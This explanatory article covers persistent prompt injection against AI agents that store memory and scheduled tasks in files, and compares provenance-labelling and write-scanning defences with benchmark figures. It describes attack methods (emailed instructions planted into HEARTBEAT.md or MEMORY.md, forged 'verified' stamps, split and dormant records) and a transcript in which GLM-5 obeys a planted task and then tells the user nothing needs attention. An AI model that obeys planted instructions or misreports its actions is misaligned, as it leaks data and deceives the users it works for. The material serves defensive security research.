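# Provenance tracking and sanitised writes as defences for AI agents that keep files and memory between sessions

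## How text planted in an agent's files outlives the session

Provenance tracking and sanitised writes defend AI agents that keep files and memory between sessions. Provenance tracking records where a piece of text came from and how far to trust it. A sanitised write is a change to the agent's stored files after a filter has removed any unauthorised instructions or marked them as data. Both address cases where an agent saves text from a web page or an email and, a week later, treats it as a standing order from its owner.

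An AI agent is a language model that can act, for example by sending messages, editing files and running commands. The model itself only produces text and remembers nothing once a session ends. Its tools, files, memory and rules come from the agent harness, the software around the model. (Usage varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the loop that runs the model, carries out the tool calls it requests and ends the run, and counts prompts and tool descriptions as scaffolding.) To give the agent some continuity, the harness reloads the workspace state in later sessions. This state consists of files, memories, skills and scheduled tasks.

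OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent released in November 2025, is a good example because it keeps most of its workspace state in a folder of plain text files that anyone can open. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the harness copies several of these files into the system prompt, the text the model receives before anything the user types, on the first turn of a new session. AGENTS.md holds operating instructions. MEMORY.md holds long-term memory, such as the owner's preferences, and OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* advises loading it only in the owner's private session, never in group chats. Skills are folders of instructions for particular jobs, often with scripts attached, and a skill in the workspace overrides a bundled one of the same name. HEARTBEAT.md is a checklist for automatic runs. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the harness starts a run every thirty minutes by default,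 with a message telling the agent to read that file and "Follow it strictly."

Much of this is control content, meaning text that tells the agent how to behave, and the agent can write it as well as read it. The agent edits HEARTBEAT.md on request, and the instruction template that comes with OpenClaw lets it update MEMORY.md without asking. This is deliberate, since an assistant that asked permission before noting each preference would be tiresome. But *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) points out that these are plain files with no integrity check. When the next session loads them, a line the agent copied from an email looks the same as a line the owner typed.

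### Planting and triggering

Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in material an agent reads while working for someone else. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, list web pages, retrieved documents, emails and tool outputs as carriers. The attack works because the model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and sometimes mistakes the material for instructions. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns that restricting who can message the agent does not solve this, because the content itself carries the attack.

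In the simple form of the attack, the agent misbehaves only in the session where it meets the hidden text. The persistent form has two stages. In planting, the agent saves the attacker's text into its workspace state. In triggering, a later session loads that text and the agent acts on it. Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, compare the two forms with reflected and stored cross-site scripting, attacks on websites in which an outsider's code runs in a visitor's browser. Reflected code arrives in a single request, while stored code is saved on the site and runs whenever someone loads the page.

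*After the Attacker Leaves* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a transcript that shows both stages. While GLM-5 is working through an inbox, it reads an email, apparently from a colleague, asking it to restore a weekly status task in HEARTBEAT.md. GLM-5 treats the request as another chore and adds the entry, and the session ends with the user's job done. At the next heartbeat, the agent opens the file, finds what looks like ordinary workflow, sends a colleague a status message containing the attacker's link, and reports that nothing needs attention. GPT-5.4 received the same email but left the file alone and flagged the request for the user, because the only basis for the new automatic task was an email.

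Most of this research assumes a fairly weak attacker, who can write outside content that the agent will read but cannot tamper with the user's prompt, the model or the harness. Xu and colleagues add that the attacker cannot open the memory files directly and has no further contact with the agent after the first, so any later harm has to come through the agent's own record-keeping. In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this the external content attacker and assume that the agent's core, the operating system and the model's weights are sound.

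NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes a test in which a malicious code library overwrote the AGENTS.md file of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the agent obeyed the new file. The library was already running code on the machine, and OpenAI concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised library. The test still shows a limit of the defences, since a harness that checks the agent's own writes misses any write that bypasses it.

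Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were hiding instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in, asking it to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft counted more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies. This is a count of attempts and does not show how many assistants complied. Because the instructions arrive in the user's own prompt, a defence that trusts everything in that prompt would not block them.

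### How often it works

To measure planting and triggering separately, Xu and colleagues built CarryoverBench, which has 101 attack tasks across 12 personal-assistant scenarios such as banking, email and travel booking. In 35 tasks, the attack is meant to cause harm in the same session. Another 30 use the scheduled channel, HEARTBEAT.md, and 36 use the memory channel, MEMORY.md. They tested five models on Nanobot, a small open-source harness that handles memory and scheduling much as OpenClaw does.

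Five more rounds followed the planting session, each with a fresh agent that had no chat history but the same files on disk. In the scheduled channel, the agent received only the standard wake-up message. In the memory channel, it received an everyday follow-up request that did not mention memory. A rule-based program searched the agent's tool calls for the attacker's address or link. Xu and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge, partly because the transcripts contain injected text that could sway the judge too.

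The table gives their results without any added defence, as percentages of all tasks in each channel.

| Model | Scheduled: planted | Triggered, round 1 | Triggered, round 5 | Memory: planted | Triggered, round 1 | Triggered, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 93.3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 66.7 | 44.4 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.0 | 56.7 | 50.0 | 47.2 | 30.6 | 36.1 |
| GLM-5 | 40.0 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 25.0 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
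| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, is the product of the two stages:

ASR = Pr(planted) × Pr(triggered | planted)

For example, Qwen3-235B saved the attacker's text in 28 of 30 tasks (93.3%) in the scheduled channel. In 25 of those 28 tasks (89.3%), the text triggered in at least one of the five rounds. Multiplying the two rates gives 83.3%, or 25 of 30 tasks. The formula holds even if the two stages are not independent, as long as the second rate is calculated only over tasks where the text was saved.

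The ASR counts each task once, no matter how often it triggers, so it understates what a scheduled attack can do. Over five rounds with Qwen, 28 planted tasks triggered a total of 113 times, about four times each. A heartbeat every thirty minutes produces 48 rounds a day.

Triggering did not measurably fade in the benchmark. Between the first and fifth rounds, the number of tasks triggered through the scheduled channel fell by two each for Gemini and Qwen and by one for GLM-5, while the number triggered through the memory channel rose by two for Gemini. This stability is not very surprising, because each round nearly repeated the one before, with the same file, the same request and no chat history.

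*MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real use by putting unrelated work sessions between planting and triggering. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with GPT-5 as the model, the share of saved rules that redirected the later task fell from 70% with no sessions in between to 60% after four. With Gemini 2.5 Flash it fell from 62.5% to 50%. This fading is too small to rely on for protection. In the main experiment, on OpenClaw and Claude Code, saved rules redirected 59% to 76% of later tasks. In more than half of the cases the agent also finished the user's task and showed no odd behaviour, so the user had little to notice. These figures are little evidence of how hard planting is, because the first task invites the agent to adopt a working convention.

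For an attacker, the weakness of a planted memory is that it depends on the user's later request to trigger it, whereas a scheduled task does not. When Xu and colleagues varied the follow-up request for GLM-5 and Qwen, planted memories triggered in more than half of cases if the user repeated or rephrased the original request. If the user asked for something different, even in the same domain, none of the 34 planted memories triggered.

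### Which stage is the weak one

Xu and colleagues conclude that once planted text has been saved, the trigger stage often adds little protection. Their numbers support this, but with some caveats. The scheduled figure rests on a single planted task for GPT-5.4 and on three for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The conditional rate covers only texts that the model had agreed to save, so the same model had already accepted each one once. Nanobot also loads MEMORY.md under a directive to "apply saved preferences automatically as standing instructions, no confirmation needed", which comes close to instructing the model to follow any planted text saved there.

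GLM-5 is the partial exception. In the memory channel, it saved nine planted texts but acted on four. There is no sign in the logs that it had spotted the planted notes. It hesitated over unfamiliar outside addresses and consulted the user, sometimes also dropping part of the legitimate job. In scheduled runs, there was no user to consult, and all 12 of its planted tasks triggered at least once.

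Gadgil and colleagues found more mixed results when they placed the text directly in the files, skipping the planting stage. In ten trials of each attack, Claude Opus 4.7 never followed a planted rule to expose a private key, but it followed a rule to install an outdated software package with known security holes in nine. GPT-5.5 also refused the first rule and followed the second in eight trials. Models do resist stored text that is plainly malicious, but they often follow instructions that look like routine housekeeping, as those in the CarryoverBench attacks do.

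How often planting succeeds is less certain. In the scheduled channel of CarryoverBench, the rate ranges from 3.3% to 93.3% depending on the model. Gadgil and colleagues tried to use outside content to make Claude Code and Codex overwrite their memory files. They found that such attacks "do not trivially succeed", but their attempts were exploratory and they did not measure a success rate. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in a live OpenClaw agent in 87.5% to 100% of attempts. However, they sent the text to the agent as prompts, which assumes a much stronger attacker than one who can only write a web page.

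The attack's success rate also depends on the harness. When Xu and colleagues moved the memory tasks to another harness, Hermes, the rate fell from 52.8% to 27.8% for Qwen. It also fell for the other three models they tried there, but not to zero. Hermes has a scanner for suspicious memory text, but it matched none of the 89 files carrying the attack. Xu and colleagues attributed the improvement to the models' own caution, which Hermes's richer set of tools seemed to bring out.

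### Older ideas that the defences borrow

In 1977 Kenneth Biba, at the MITRE Corporation, addressed a version of this problem by proposing that every program and file have an integrity level. A program may not write to anything above its own level or read anything below it, so unreliable data cannot flow into reliable data. This strict rule would be impractical for an agent, since reading unreliable data is most of its job. Biba also described a looser version, the low-water mark, in which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least reliable data it has read. Under that rule an agent could read a stranger's email but could not then edit AGENTS.md.

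In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described a model for commercial bookkeeping in which unreliable data can become trusted only through a procedure certified for that purpose. The procedure either turns an input, such as a typed order form, into a valid record or rejects it. The equivalent for an agent is promotion, which changes a stored claim from untrusted to trusted after a check or the user's approval.

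The reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force, is a mechanism that checks every access, that nobody can tamper with, and that is small enough to test thoroughly. A language model is poorly suited to this role because the text it has to judge can also steer it. The check is therefore placed outside the model, in an enforcement gate that allows or refuses a write or an action. Xu and colleagues recommend much the same approach, having found that warnings and "untrusted" markers in the model's input mostly reduced planting and had little effect on triggering.

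A defence can act at five points along the path of a planted text. When the agent reads the text, the harness can attach a provenance label, which records the text's source and how far to trust it. When the agent writes, a gate can inspect the change before it reaches a file that later sessions will load. Rewriting is harder to defend, because when the agent summarises a web page in its own words, the summary can lose the label and be mistaken for the agent's own thought. When the agent acts, a check can test whether a payment or a message rests on text that had no authority to justify it. If all of these fail, repair means finding and removing the planted text and whatever the agent has since derived from it.

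## Recording where text came from

*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes PPMF (Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall), a system with a fairly full provenance label. PPMF sits between an agent and its memory and gives every memory six fields: the content, its source, a trust level, a history of how the text was transformed, risk labels, and a flag for anything derived from outside material. The language model that writes the memory supplies only the content. The harness fills in the other five fields from its own event log, and the enforcement gate reads those five and ignores the content.

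The harness has to label text by the channel it arrived on because the text itself can contain false claims about its source. A web page can include the sentence "the user has confirmed this", and a summary of the page may repeat it. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) describes a system called TMA-NM with four channels that the harness can tell apart without reading the text: the user's prompt, an authenticated tool, the agent's own writing, and untrusted outside content.

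Inferring a text's origin from its wording works badly. Xu, Xiao and colleagues turned 726 recorded agent runs into memory tests, 629 of them attacks, and tried a checker that inferred each memory's origin from its text. The checker let 98.4% of the attacks through on a permissive setting, and on a strict setting it blocked every attack and every legitimate action. Louck tested attacks that put forged stamps such as "[Finance-verified]" in untrusted text. With no defence, 22.2% of these attacks succeeded, and with a language model acting as judge, 12.9% did. None succeeded against TMA-NM, because it goes by the channel through which text arrives, and a stamp inside a web page still arrives through the web channel.

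### Labels within one session

The idea comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security that attaches labels to data and tracks them through a program. Two systems from 2025 applied it to AI agents, but only within a single session.

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, splits the work between two language models. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted material and extracts what the plan needs, such as an email address. An interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and the people allowed to read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call.

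Suppose the plan is to read a chat channel, find Bob's address in it and send Bob a message. An attacker who posts in the channel cannot add a step to the plan, because the privileged model never reads the channel. The attacker can still get the wrong address extracted, but that address carries a tag showing it came from the channel, and a policy can block messages to addresses with that tag.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft on similar lines. Each tool result has a metadata field with two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). When FIDES combines data, the result takes the stricter label. Text drawn from a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted, and if Ann, Bea and Carl may read one document and Bea, Carl and Dan another, only Bea and Carl may read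 a text based on both. The basic rule for a consequential tool call is

label(call) ⊔ label(argument 1) ⊔ … ⊔ label(argument n) = trusted

where ⊔ means "take the stricter of the two". A single untrusted ingredient is enough to block the call.

Applied naively, this rule has the same drawback as Biba's low-water mark, because one email makes the whole conversation untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the planning model only the variables' names. If a user asks it to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, FIDES has a quarantined model write the summary into a variable, then calls the messaging tool with that variable as the message. Only the user's request determines the tool and recipient, and the policy can accept an untrusted message body. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces the use of this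 technique in both CaMeL and FIDES to the "Dual LLM" pattern that the developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

FIDES stopped every attack on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office and banking tasks with planted instructions, when its policy checks were on. Costa and colleagues found that with the checks off, practical attacks got through every design they tried, including FIDES, so labels protect an agent only if something checks them.

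### Labels that outlast the session

Labels recording where text came from may be gone by the time a planted line in MEMORY.md triggers. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, point out that FIDES checks labels while the agent is planning but does not carry them over when the agent writes a derived note to memory. Louck makes the same criticism of both FIDES and CaMeL, but the supporting benchmark is weaker evidence than it looks. It tested a stand-in rule that treats everything in memory as clean, rather than CaMeL or FIDES themselves. With or without this rule, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, and the lack of difference follows from the rule's assumption.

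The gap also looks fixable. The formal model of FIDES already labels any stored item that a tool may write to. To extend protection across sessions, the harness would have to save those labels and reload them with the files. It would also have to label each entry separately, because under the stricter-label rule one line copied from an email would make all of MEMORY.md untrusted, including the owner's preferences.

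Several systems now keep a label with each saved entry. MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou) stores a particularly detailed record. It names the writer, gives a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the original source and another of the model's context, and lists the earlier entries that influenced the new one. The table compares MemLineage's labels with those of PPMF and TMA-NM.

| System | Labels, least trusted first | What sets the label | If the origin is unclear |
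|---|---|---|---|
| PPMF | Unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed, system | The arrival channel, plus confirmations recorded in the user interface | Unknown |
| MemLineage | External, derived-untrusted, derived-trusted, trusted | The source for new text, the parent entries for derived text | Trusted, if no parent had a strong enough influence |
| TMA-NM | Untrusted external, agent, then trusted tool and user together | The authenticated channel | Untrusted external |

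The systems differ most in how they label the agent's own notes. TMA-NM gives notes a middle label, which lets them inform an answer but not justify an action, and lowers the label if a note draws on untrusted text. MemLineage works out the label from the note's parent entries. PPMF uses the least trusted source behind each claim in the note. Tool output is also awkward to label. Ouyang and Hou describe a "semi-trusted" class for the output of audited tools, but their record allows only the four values in the table, so an integrator has to choose one of those for such output.

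### What signatures and logs add

If the label is stored in the same file as the text, anyone who can edit the text can also edit the label. MemLineage therefore signs each entry with the writer's private key. The signature covers every field, including the trust level and the list of parents, and the harness drops any entry that fails the signature check on loading. MemLineage also records each entry in an append-only log, like those browsers use to audit website certificates. Deleting a memory adds a marker to the log and leaves the original record in place.

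Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, use a simpler hash chain for an agent's working state. (Rajagopalan works at MACAW Security, on whose platform they built it.) Each step computes a new fingerprint from the previous one, the signature on the request, and the result:

H(n+1) = SHA256(H(n) ‖ signature ‖ result)

Here ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. Changing anything in the past changes every fingerprint after it.

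Signatures would help against the malicious library in NVIDIA's test, which bypassed the agent to overwrite AGENTS.md. A harness that checked signatures when loading files would reject the new file, unless the library could also access the signing key. Ouyang and Hou assume it cannot, which is a fairly big assumption about code already running on the same machine.

A signature shows who wrote an entry and that nobody has altered it since, but not what the entry was derived from. When an agent summarises a poisoned web page, it signs the summary, and the signature is valid. The hash chain has the same limit, because text goes into the fingerprint whatever it contains.

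Ouyang and Hou tested signatures alone against three kinds of attack. Signatures stopped planted entries that carried an unregistered key. They failed against poisoned entries that the agent had saved under its own key, and against a harmful note that the agent had written from outside material. The full system, which also tracks parent entries, stopped all three. The test was scripted and used no live model, so each result is either 0 or 1, and the test shows which mechanism catches which attack but not how often. The results still count against signatures as a sole defence, because an attacker who can only write web pages and emails doesn't need to forge an entry when the agent writes it.

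Logs do even less to prevent an attack. When Louck removed the log from TMA-NM, neither the attack success rate nor the share of completed tasks changed. A log is useful after an attack, when someone has to work out which entries to remove. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do in *From Agent Traces to Trust* and found little reporting of tamper-evident records. Going by Louck's result, this is mainly a problem for investigating attacks rather than preventing them.

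### When the label is wrong

Everything above depends on the first label being right, and assigning that label is the weakest part of the approach. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, call the assignment of labels "under-specified in every system we surveyed". They expect deployments to fail at this step, for example when determining which part of a message came from whom.

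FIDES, MemLineage and TMA-NM all trust the user's message by default. If a user pastes a paragraph from a website into the chat, a harness that gives the whole message one label cannot separate that paragraph from the user's own words. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft reported have the same effect with a single click. PPMF should be somewhat less exposed, because it lets text from the user's history justify opening a saved workflow but requires a recorded confirmation for a payment or an email. Tricking the user into confirming would still work, and Xu, Xiao and colleagues leave that outside their threat model.

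Labels can also be missing. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats text as trusted if its label is forgotten. MemLineage similarly labels a new note trusted when its scoring finds no parent entry with enough influence on the note. Ouyang and Hou call this conservative because, they argue, the system should not invent an untrusted ancestor. In security, a conservative default usually means treating text of unknown origin as untrusted, and they concede that an attacker who can lower the influence scores will get a trusted label.

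They also mention that an operator can reverse the default, though this causes more false alarms. Louck measured this tradeoff on a simplified gate of the same type, with three models. With "allow" as the default, 78% of attacks that relied on the agent's own paraphrase succeeded. With "deny" as the default, none succeeded, but the share of legitimate actions that went through when the origin was unclear fell from 100% to zero.

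PPMF treats a missing source as unknown, a missing confirmation as no confirmation, and a missing risk label as the highest risk. Xu, Xiao and colleagues tested this by removing or altering labels in their 726 recorded runs.

| Change to the labels | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Source missing in 10% | 0% | 88.7% |
| Source missing in 20% | 0% | 81.4% |
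| Source, confirmation and risk each missing in 10% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Source changed to "user history" in 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Confirmation forged in 10% | 8.8% | 100% |
| Risk lowered to "read-only" in 10% | 11.2% | 100% |

The first row is close to true by definition, because the legitimate cases are the ones that come with a recorded confirmation, and the gate lets risky actions through only with one. In the other rows, missing labels caused some of the user's actions to be blocked but let no attack in. Forged confirmations and lowered risk levels were far worse, since corrupting about a tenth of the labels let through about a tenth of the attacks. Every attack in these runs succeeded without a defence, so a wrong label of this sort seems to leave its entry with no protection. A real attacker would corrupt the specific label that mattered for the attack, rather than one label in ten.

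Changing the source to "user history" did no harm, because that level is still too low to authorise a risky action. This is a reason to have more than two levels, since with only "trusted" and "untrusted", any mistake in the attacker's favour gives the text full trust.

A compromised tool is harder to deal with, because the harness cannot detect anything wrong with its label. Louck proposes verifying each tool's identity, for example through signed responses, and requiring two independent trusted sources before an untrusted claim can justify an action. In a test with three models, no attack succeeded with one compromised source, but 67% of attempts succeeded with two independent compromised sources.

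But this covers only a compromised tool that confirms a claim from another source. Under Louck's rule, the harness looks for a second source only if the value depends on an untrusted memory. If the compromised tool is itself the source of a false bank account number, the number carries the trusted-tool label and the payment goes ahead. Louck lists a fully compromised trusted tool as the main remaining risk.

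### Fitting labels to existing agents

The research systems are add-ons that bring labelling to existing agent software. MemLineage and PPMF run as layers on LangGraph, a framework for building agents. Louck attached TMA-NM to Mem0, a memory product that uses a language model to condense what it stores. Across six models, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 episodes without the defence and in none with it. Mem0 rewrote the stored text freely, but the labels survived because TMA-NM kept them in a separate record.

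Provenance tracking would be harder to add to OpenClaw's workspace. Its plain text files have no field for a label that the agent couldn't overwrite, so the record would again have to be stored elsewhere. The owner can also change a rule in AGENTS.md by hand, and because the harness doesn't monitor such edits, the changed line would have no label at the next session. The harness would then have to either ignore its owner's instructions or trust unlabelled lines, including any that a malicious library adds.

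## Scanning writes and saving a cleaned copy: DASGuard

Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, address the problem of unlabelled files by checking changes to the files. Their defence, DASGuard (Detect, Attribute and Sanitise), runs in the harness after the agent proposes a tool call or file edit and before it takes effect. DASGuard looks for control content in the proposal and works out who asked for it. It then allows the operation, saves a cleaned version, or refuses it. It keeps its labels and past findings in its own log, so the files need no extra fields.

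### Finding control content in an edit

DASGuard maintains a content-source graph. Each node is a piece of content, such as a message from the user, a tool's output or a workspace file, and each edge records that one piece came from another. Every node has one of three labels:

- Trusted, for text from the user or the system prompt.
- Clean, for workspace content that doesn't overlap with anything DASGuard flagged in an earlier step.
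- Untrusted, for everything else, which mostly means tool output and workspace text that does overlap with an earlier finding.

Unlike the other labels, Clean doesn't record where a file came from, only that DASGuard has not yet found anything wrong with it. If the detector misses a planted line, that line is later part of a Clean file. So is a line that a malicious library wrote into AGENTS.md without going through the harness. PPMF, which bases trust on the arrival channel, would trust neither line.

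When the agent proposes a file edit, the harness applies it to a shadow copy, a duplicate that nothing else reads. DASGuard scans only the spans that changed and keeps the rest as it was. It therefore leaves alone any rules the owner wrote in AGENTS.md before the agent's edit. But it also leaves alone anything an attacker planted before DASGuard was running, at least until the agent copies that text or acts on it.

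The detector checks whether the changed text contains a span of control content, and whether the operation would put that span somewhere sensitive, such as memory, a policy file, or the instructions for a tool or skill. It gives each span s a score:

D(s) = max{R(s), E(s), M(s)}

R(s) measures how well the span matches a set of written rules. E(s) compares the span's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with examples of different kinds of control text. M(s) compares the span with DASGuard's earlier findings. The formula takes the maximum, so one strong signal is enough to make D(s) high. A politely worded order that matches no written rule can still score highly on E(s), whereas an average would lower its overall score. But a false alarm from any one signal is also enough to make D(s) high. A span becomes a candidate for the next stage if D(s) passes a threshold or if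 the span triggers one of a few protected rules.

Two results give reason to doubt any defence that begins by scanning text. Hermes's scanner, as mentioned earlier, matched none of the 89 files that carried an attack. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, planted false memories through emails and calendar invitations, then ran the same texts through two prompt-injection detectors. A model trained to detect injections caught none of them. A general-purpose model prompted to look for injections caught 85% of the texts phrased as orders, but only 6% of those phrased as polite requests or false statements.

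DASGuard has a somewhat easier task than these detectors, which had to identify attacks. It only has to detect that a text gives an order or sets a rule, and can use the source label to determine whether that order or rule is legitimate. That should help with polite requests, but it helps much less with false statements, which may not look like control content at all.

Attackers can also split an instruction into pieces. DASGuard joins nearby fragments if together they form one instruction, for example an action, a target and a phrase that makes it permanent. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much splitting helps the attacker, using 1,227 test cases and ten models. It compared a single harmful record, a set of records that are harmless individually, and a dormant record that matters only in a particular situation. The table shows how often, in percent, the agent behaved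 as the attacker wanted. DASGuard is not among the defences in the table.

| Defence | Single record | Split across records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4 | 51.7 | 76.7 |
| Consistency check before saving | 4.8 | 22.5 | 27.8 |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.4 | 29.8 | 37.0 |
| Language model judges each write | 12.1 | 22.4 | 19.2 |

The consistency check cut attacks that used a single record by about 90%, but those that used split records by little more than half. Gao and colleagues conclude that filters that check records as they are written have an inherent weakness, because they approve records that only become harmful later.

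Dormant records should be less of a problem for DASGuard than for these filters, because a rule about what to do with the month-end report is already a rule when the agent saves it, even if it does no harm until the end of the month. Split records look harder to catch. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, the attacker mentions in one conversation that there are two deployment environments, in another that the new one is faster, and in a third what its address is. None of these statements is an instruction, and they may be far apart in the file. DASGuard could use its history of findings to connect them only if it had already flagged one.

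### Deciding what to do with a flagged span

DASGuard identifies each candidate's source, destination and role (such as a directive, a memory rule or a change of policy), and checks whether anyone with authority asked for it. For this check, it turns the trusted text into a list of permitted actions and targets. A candidate is authorised only if a permission explicitly matches it, and a prohibition overrides a permission. A user who asks for a weekly status task in HEARTBEAT.md has authorised that task, but not an emailed instruction to include an outside link in every status message.

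The four factors add up to an attribution score for the finding f:

Attr(f) = clip(w(source) + w(destination) + w(role) + w(authorisation))

Each w is a weight, and "clip" keeps the total between 0 and 1. The risk score then combines three groups of evidence in the same way:

Risk(f) = clip(Φ_attr + Φ_sem + Φ_ctx)

Here Φ_attr summarises the attribution. Φ_sem covers what the detector found, including D(s) and any joined fragments. Φ_ctx covers the circumstances, such as how consequential the operation is and whether it reuses text that DASGuard has already flagged. DASGuard may send ambiguous cases to a language model for review.

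It then goes through four rules in order and applies the first that fits:

1. Block the finding if it reaches a protected surface and no trusted text clearly authorises it.
2. Preserve it if trusted text does authorise it.
3. Sanitise it if the risk score reaches the threshold and the source label is not a trusted one.
4. Otherwise preserve it.

Protected surfaces are external actions, system actions and updates to control content. If DASGuard blocks any finding, the whole operation is rejected. If it blocks none but sanitises at least one, the harness saves the cleaned shadow copy. If it preserves every finding, the harness carries out the original operation.

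The order matters because the risk score isn't used until the third rule. Once DASGuard has flagged part of an outgoing message, a low score can't clear it, and neither can the reviewing model, which can't override a protected block. Writing bland, low-scoring text doesn't help an attacker at that point, though it may still keep the text from being flagged.

Read literally, these rules allow less cleaning than the name "Sanitise" suggests. Updates to control content are a protected surface, so if the agent tries to add an unauthorised rule to AGENTS.md, DASGuard should reject the whole edit, including any legitimate changes. Cleaning would then apply mainly to less sensitive files, such as project notes that the agent may read again. It is also unclear whether Clean counts as a trusted label in the third rule, since Tan and colleagues define the exempt group only as "the set of trusted labels".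 If it does, a planted line that the detector misses once could be exempt from cleaning in every later step.

Sanitising can mean removing a clear backdoor, quoting an untrusted claim as data, or marking a weak claim as unverified. Removal is the safest, because the other two rely on the model to follow the mark. Xu and colleagues tested something similar on CarryoverBench by wrapping the memory and heartbeat files in a notice telling the model to treat the contents as data. With Qwen3-235B, 90.0% of the planted scheduled tasks still triggered with the notice, compared with 89.3% without it. For planted memories, the rates were 82.4% with the notice and 79.2% without it. This test was harsher than what DASGuard's marks would face, because the notice covered the whole file, including entries the agent was supposed to follow. Marking only a suspicious sentence might work better, but a defence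 shouldn't depend on it.

### The release report, step by step

Tan and colleagues illustrate the threat with a release report. According to a project note, every release report should include a short diagnostic block. A configuration file then sets private_notes.txt as the source of the block's contents. The next time the user asks for a release report, the agent may put private text into a document that other people can read. Suppose both rules arrive in tool output and the agent tries to save each one to the workspace.

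The first case is the project note, which is labelled Untrusted because it arrived from a tool. The agent proposes adding the line to its own notes, and the harness makes the edit in a shadow copy, where the new line is the only changed span. The line may resemble the detector's examples because it is a standing instruction, but it mentions nothing secret and sends nothing anywhere. If DASGuard does flag it, the attribution records that the source is untrusted, the destination is a project file, the line acts as a directive, and the user didn't authorise it, having never mentioned diagnostics. A project note is probably not a protected surface, so the outcome depends on the risk score. If the score is above the threshold, DASGuard saves the notes without the line or with the line quoted as somebody's claim; otherwise, it saves the line as written.

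DASGuard should catch the edit to the configuration file more easily, because the new rule has an action (copying), a target (the private notes) and a condition that makes it permanent (every diagnostic block). If DASGuard flagged the earlier line, the new one may also score on M(s) and on context. If the configuration file counts as control content, DASGuard blocks the edit whatever its score, since no trusted text authorises it.

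Detection has become harder again by the time the user asks for the report. The request authorises a release report but doesn't mention private notes. The text the agent is about to write is somebody's private notes, which may contain no instructions, so a scanner looking for control content has little to find. The remaining clue is the text's connection to the rule that caused the copying. DASGuard can make that connection if it flagged the rule earlier, but it may have nothing to connect the text to if it missed both earlier edits.

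If DASGuard does make the connection, it can save the report to an unprotected local file with the diagnostic block removed, but it blocks the agent from posting the report to an outside service.

### Why a file can be cleaned and a sent message cannot

The harness can apply a local file edit to a shadow copy first, inspect the result and remove a line if necessary before replacing the real file. If the cleaning goes wrong, the old version is still there. A message or payment, however, takes effect once it leaves the machine. DASGuard could in principle rewrite an email before sending it, but if the new version still contained something private, nobody could retrieve it. Tan and colleagues therefore designed DASGuard to block unauthorised external actions and never rewrite them.

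*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness layer that postpones external actions instead of blocking them outright. Local edits go to a shadow copy, much as in DASGuard, while messages and other outgoing requests wait in an outbox. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether the agent has permission to send it. Cordon then checks the task's edits and outgoing actions together before it releases anything.

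Cordon is useful when every step looks reasonable by itself. In Chen and colleagues' main example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them, and prepares a message to the on-call team. Reading logs and messaging the team are both normal, but Cordon can detect that the message draws on a summary of something secret, even if the key itself no longer appears in it. The last step of the release-report attack is similar.

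Cordon also runs shell commands on a temporary copy of the workspace, which exposes writes that aren't obvious from the command. In one test, the agent ran a routine-looking helper command that added data to a configuration file for SSH, a remote-login program. Nothing in the tool call indicated this, but the changed file appeared in the copy and Cordon stopped the write. DASGuard also depends on the harness to observe writes, so it would miss this one if the harness watched only the file-editing tool.

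Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful effect in all 45, versions of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The rules that Cordon enforces also defined what counted as a violation, which makes the perfect score less impressive. An outbox also has a practical limit, because the harness has to release an email before the task is finished if the agent needs the reply to continue.

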